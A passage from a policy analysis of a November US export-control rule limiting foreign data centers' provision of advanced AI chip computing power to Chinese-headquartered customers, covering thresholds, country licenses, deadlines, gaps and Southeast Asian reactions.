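Some data centers might already have received chips without the necessary license. This is a serious problem for operators because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also restrict using or servicing items that someone else exported unlawfully. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, BIS said that "bona fide operators" that otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips. Baker McKenzie discussed this passage under the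 heading "Safe Harbor?" The protection was uncertain because each operator had to judge whether BIS would consider it bona fide.

Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would address remote access more directly by adding it to the activities that BIS may control under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could issue the November rule under its existing powers because the rule requires a license for supplying the chips or changing their use, and does not treat the rental itself as an export. This approach also limits what the rule can cover.

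### How section 744.24 works

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. As Morrison Foerster explain it, a supplier needs a license when all of the following are true:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is excluded.
2. The supplier is exporting or reexporting the item, or transferring it within a foreign country.
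3. The supplier has "knowledge" at that time that the item will be used in a data center providing more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to certain customers.
4. Those customers are headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there.

BIS reviews license applications case by case. The control covers indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by selling through a reseller. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so putting a covered chip into a foreign-made server does not remove the license requirement.

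The control also applies long after a chip has been delivered. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, and two years later rents 1,000 of them, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, to a Chinese developer. The new use counts as an in-country transfer, although the chips have not crossed a border. The operator needs a license even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

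An operator with several sites may have to add their totals together. BIS counts data centers as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each provide 500 H100s to Chinese customers, or about 7.9 million TPP, are individually below the limit, but if they are linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP is above it. Large cloud companies usually connect their sites in roughly this way, because customers want their work to continue if one site fails.

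Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. One reason may be that shared chips are hard to count. If a Chinese company rents a small part of a pool of 5,000 chips, BIS could count either only the chips the company uses or all the chips it could use.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to customers combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to providing significant computing power to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary uses "companies". If ten Chinese customers each rent 200 H100s from one data center, each is well below the limit, but their combined total is more than two and a half times the limit. A cautious operator would apply the limit to the combined total.

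BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or choose posts on social media, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption spares Chinese retailers and video apps with many foreign users. But the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, and a provider often can't see what its customers are running. A provider relying on the exemption will need a way to check, such as a contract that allows audits or records of the customer's network use.

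Finally, BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them. Foreign data centers therefore have to research their large customers.

### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS's instructions for license applications, reproduced by CustomsMobile, calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each chip. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

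12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

A data center can provide 757 H100s to Chinese customers without exceeding it. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster of 758 performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. That is enough for some kinds of training and far too little for others:

| Task | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 16 million exchanges with another model, as in the distillation example | 7.1 × 10^21 | Under 7 hours |
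| Original training of DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| A model at the 10^26 threshold of the AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | About 10.6 years |

The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from distilling an American one. It is also less than half of what the earlier AI Diffusion Rule allowed under its exception for small orders. Most companies outside D:5 countries and Macau could receive 26.9 million TPP a year under that exception, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

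If Moonshot's next model used 100 billion parameters on each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, its main training run would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations. With 10,000 rented H100s, the run would take less than two months. With 757, it would take almost two years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Moonshot would have to find a foreign operator with a license, get American chips into China, or use Chinese ones. Any of these could delay its releases, and the length of the delay would depend on licensing decisions in Washington and Beijing.

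Serving customers is less of a problem. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips. If those were H100s, the limit would allow 11 such groups at each unlinked data center. That could support a modest business abroad, though a popular chatbot needs far more.

TPP measures the speed of the chips but not how long a customer uses them. A company that rents 750 H100s all year gets more than 180 times as much computing as one that rents 1,500 for a single day, but only the second exceeds the limit. Egan and Heim's proposal to count total operations would treat these two customers more sensibly, but an operator can apply a speed limit before signing a contract, without predicting how long the customer will stay.

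### Licenses for five countries

Separately, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also restores the license requirements for countries in groups D:1 and D:4 that the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced with its worldwide system.

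Buyers in the five countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips to its data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian, Japanese or French competitor there needs one. Japan and France were among the AI Diffusion Rule's 18 listed partners, so their companies might have expected better treatment.

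BIS has a practical reason to prefer American owners, since it can investigate and punish them more easily. But the exemption gives them an advantage over companies from allied countries in a fast-growing market. The exemption covers only the new requirement for the five countries. An American-owned data center in Malaysia still needs a license under section 744.24 if it provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

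The rule may also affect chip designers in the five countries. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they have specified grounds to think otherwise. BIS has removed some of those grounds for designers in places where AI chips require a license. A company in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for a purpose other than AI could find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan.

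The list of countries can grow. The Secretary of Commerce can add any country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed possible consequences:

- import restrictions
- new license requirements for chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
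- temporary export bans and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved

The rule's summary does not define "tolerate" or specify which failures would bring which of these consequences. A government can't tell whether investigating one suspicious company would be enough or whether it has to inspect every large data center. The threat may lead governments to do more than BIS could have specified, but it also creates a risk for investors in countries not on the list. In the earlier data center example, a company that expected to learn more within a year would postpone construction if it saw more than about a 7 percent chance of losing access to chips. A license requirement is milder than losing access, but an investor who has just seen five countries added in one week might easily put the risk of some new restriction above 7 percent.

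### Three days' notice and a 90-day deadline

BIS released the rule on November 16 and put it into effect on November 19. Companies had known for three years that a rule might come, but they could not have known the 12 million limit or the list of countries. The long wait gave investors a reason to pause and Chinese customers time to sign rental contracts while they were still unrestricted.

The rule gives qualifying shipments that were already en route a conditional 30-day grace period. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

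Ninety days is very short, because the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS generally has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and it can pause that period while it waits for more information. An operator that spent a month researching its customers' owners could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. In 2025, thousands of applications stalled at BIS, and it will now receive applications from the five countries as well.

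The penalty for missing the deadline is also vague. BIS might refuse the operator's next order, add the company to the Entity List or restrict everyone who supplies it. This threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs and earns most of its money from Chinese tenants, at least until its equipment needs replacing.

BIS has to explain and apply wording that came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, which adds to the uncertainty. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in Stan's article.

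### Were earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects in which Chinese companies had remote access.

The meaning of "for" is a likely point of dispute. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips abroad "for" a company headquartered in China. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 10,000 chips in 2024 and rented them all to one Chinese tenant under a contract signed before delivery. On a broad reading, the chips were for the tenant, so the supplier should have had a license. On a narrow reading, they were for the operator, which owned and ran them, and the tenant received only a service that BIS had said was outside the EAR.

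BIS's documents give good support to the narrow reading, that earlier controls did not cover these rentals. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", and an extension would have been unnecessary if they were already covered. The *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* alert from Wiley also concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing such remote access. The broad reading is stronger where the operator was little more than a front for the tenant, or where the tenant chose and paid for the chips.

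This dispute matters more for predictability than the short notice does. A company can change its contracts to meet a new limit, but it can't undo a chip import it made two years ago based on a published opinion. If BIS treats such imports as violations, companies will have less reason to rely on its other opinions.

### What the rule leaves open

The control applies to chips in foreign data centers. A Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia does not appear to be covered, because nobody exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A Chinese company now faces very different treatment depending on how and where it uses American chips:

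| How a Chinese company uses chips such as the H200 | US treatment of the chips |
|---|---|
| Buys them for a data center in China | License, reviewed case by case under the conditions of January 2026 |
| Buys them for its own data center in another country | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP in another country | License for the supplier or operator, reviewed case by case |
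| Rents less than that in another country | No license under section 744.24 |
| Rents them in the United States | Apparently no license under section 744.24 |

Treating American data centers more leniently makes some sense, since US officials can get a court order for their records and providers can cut off a customer quickly. But that argument is weaker while no rule requires those providers to find out who their foreign customers are. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS regulate these rentals directly.

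Hidden ownership is a harder problem. The shell company in the earlier example, whose only director and shareholder is a local lawyer, rents 2,400 H100s from each of two providers. Each rental amounts to about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit. If the chips are in a foreign data center, the operator now has to look into who owns or controls the shell and can't ignore warning signs, which is an improvement on the 2009 opinion. But if the lawyer's documents are in order and someone outside China pays the bills, the operator may never have the "knowledge" that triggers the license requirement.

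Although BIS wants exporters to check for control by persons in China, the license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Some companies with close ties to China may therefore not be covered, even if their ownership is public. For example, a startup owned by several Chinese individuals, with no parent company, can move its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. An operator would have to decide whether the move was genuine.

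The shell could also divide its order among operators whose data centers are not linked. Eight operators could each provide 600 H100s, or 9.5 million TPP, without exceeding the limit. The developer could not easily train one large model this way, but it could run experiments, distill other models or serve customers. No operator would see the whole order, and the rule does not appear to create a shared register where BIS or the operators could find it.

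Operators could also avoid the rule's effects by using Chinese chips. BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend 910 chips are subject to US jurisdiction, so the rule may formally cover them. But a data center that uses only Huawei chips has little reason to fear losing American supplies. For now, Huawei's limited output is probably a bigger obstacle than the rule. If output grows, the rule could encourage operators in Southeast Asia to switch chip suppliers rather than give up their Chinese customers.

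### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani nevertheless said on November 18 that operators should comply. A photograph in Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) shows that Megaspeed was building a large data center at Kota Tinggi, Malaysia, in October. According to the article, the American crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

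Singapore's government was more concerned about its reputation. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details (AsiaOne, 2026, *US chip export control*). A government spokesperson said that Singapore does not condone companies using their connection with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Minister Josephine Teo said that the government was in talks with US officials and was still investigating Megaspeed (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

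That investigation shows how hard it is for a country to avoid the list. Singapore had been prosecuting alleged chip fraud since February 2025 and was already investigating Megaspeed, yet BIS listed Singapore. US officials may have seen the cases as confirmation that diversion was common there. But governments have less reason to look for diversion if they conclude that investigating it draws attention to the problem without protecting their chip supply. BIS could give them a reason by publishing what a country must do to be removed from the list.

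CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) quotes experts who see a risk to Southeast Asia's reputation and AI plans, but it also presents the curbs as a chance to strengthen oversight. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support with the licensing requirements, which are a more immediate concern for companies. Companies can submit questions to BIS in public comments until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to answer before existing data centers must have their licenses.
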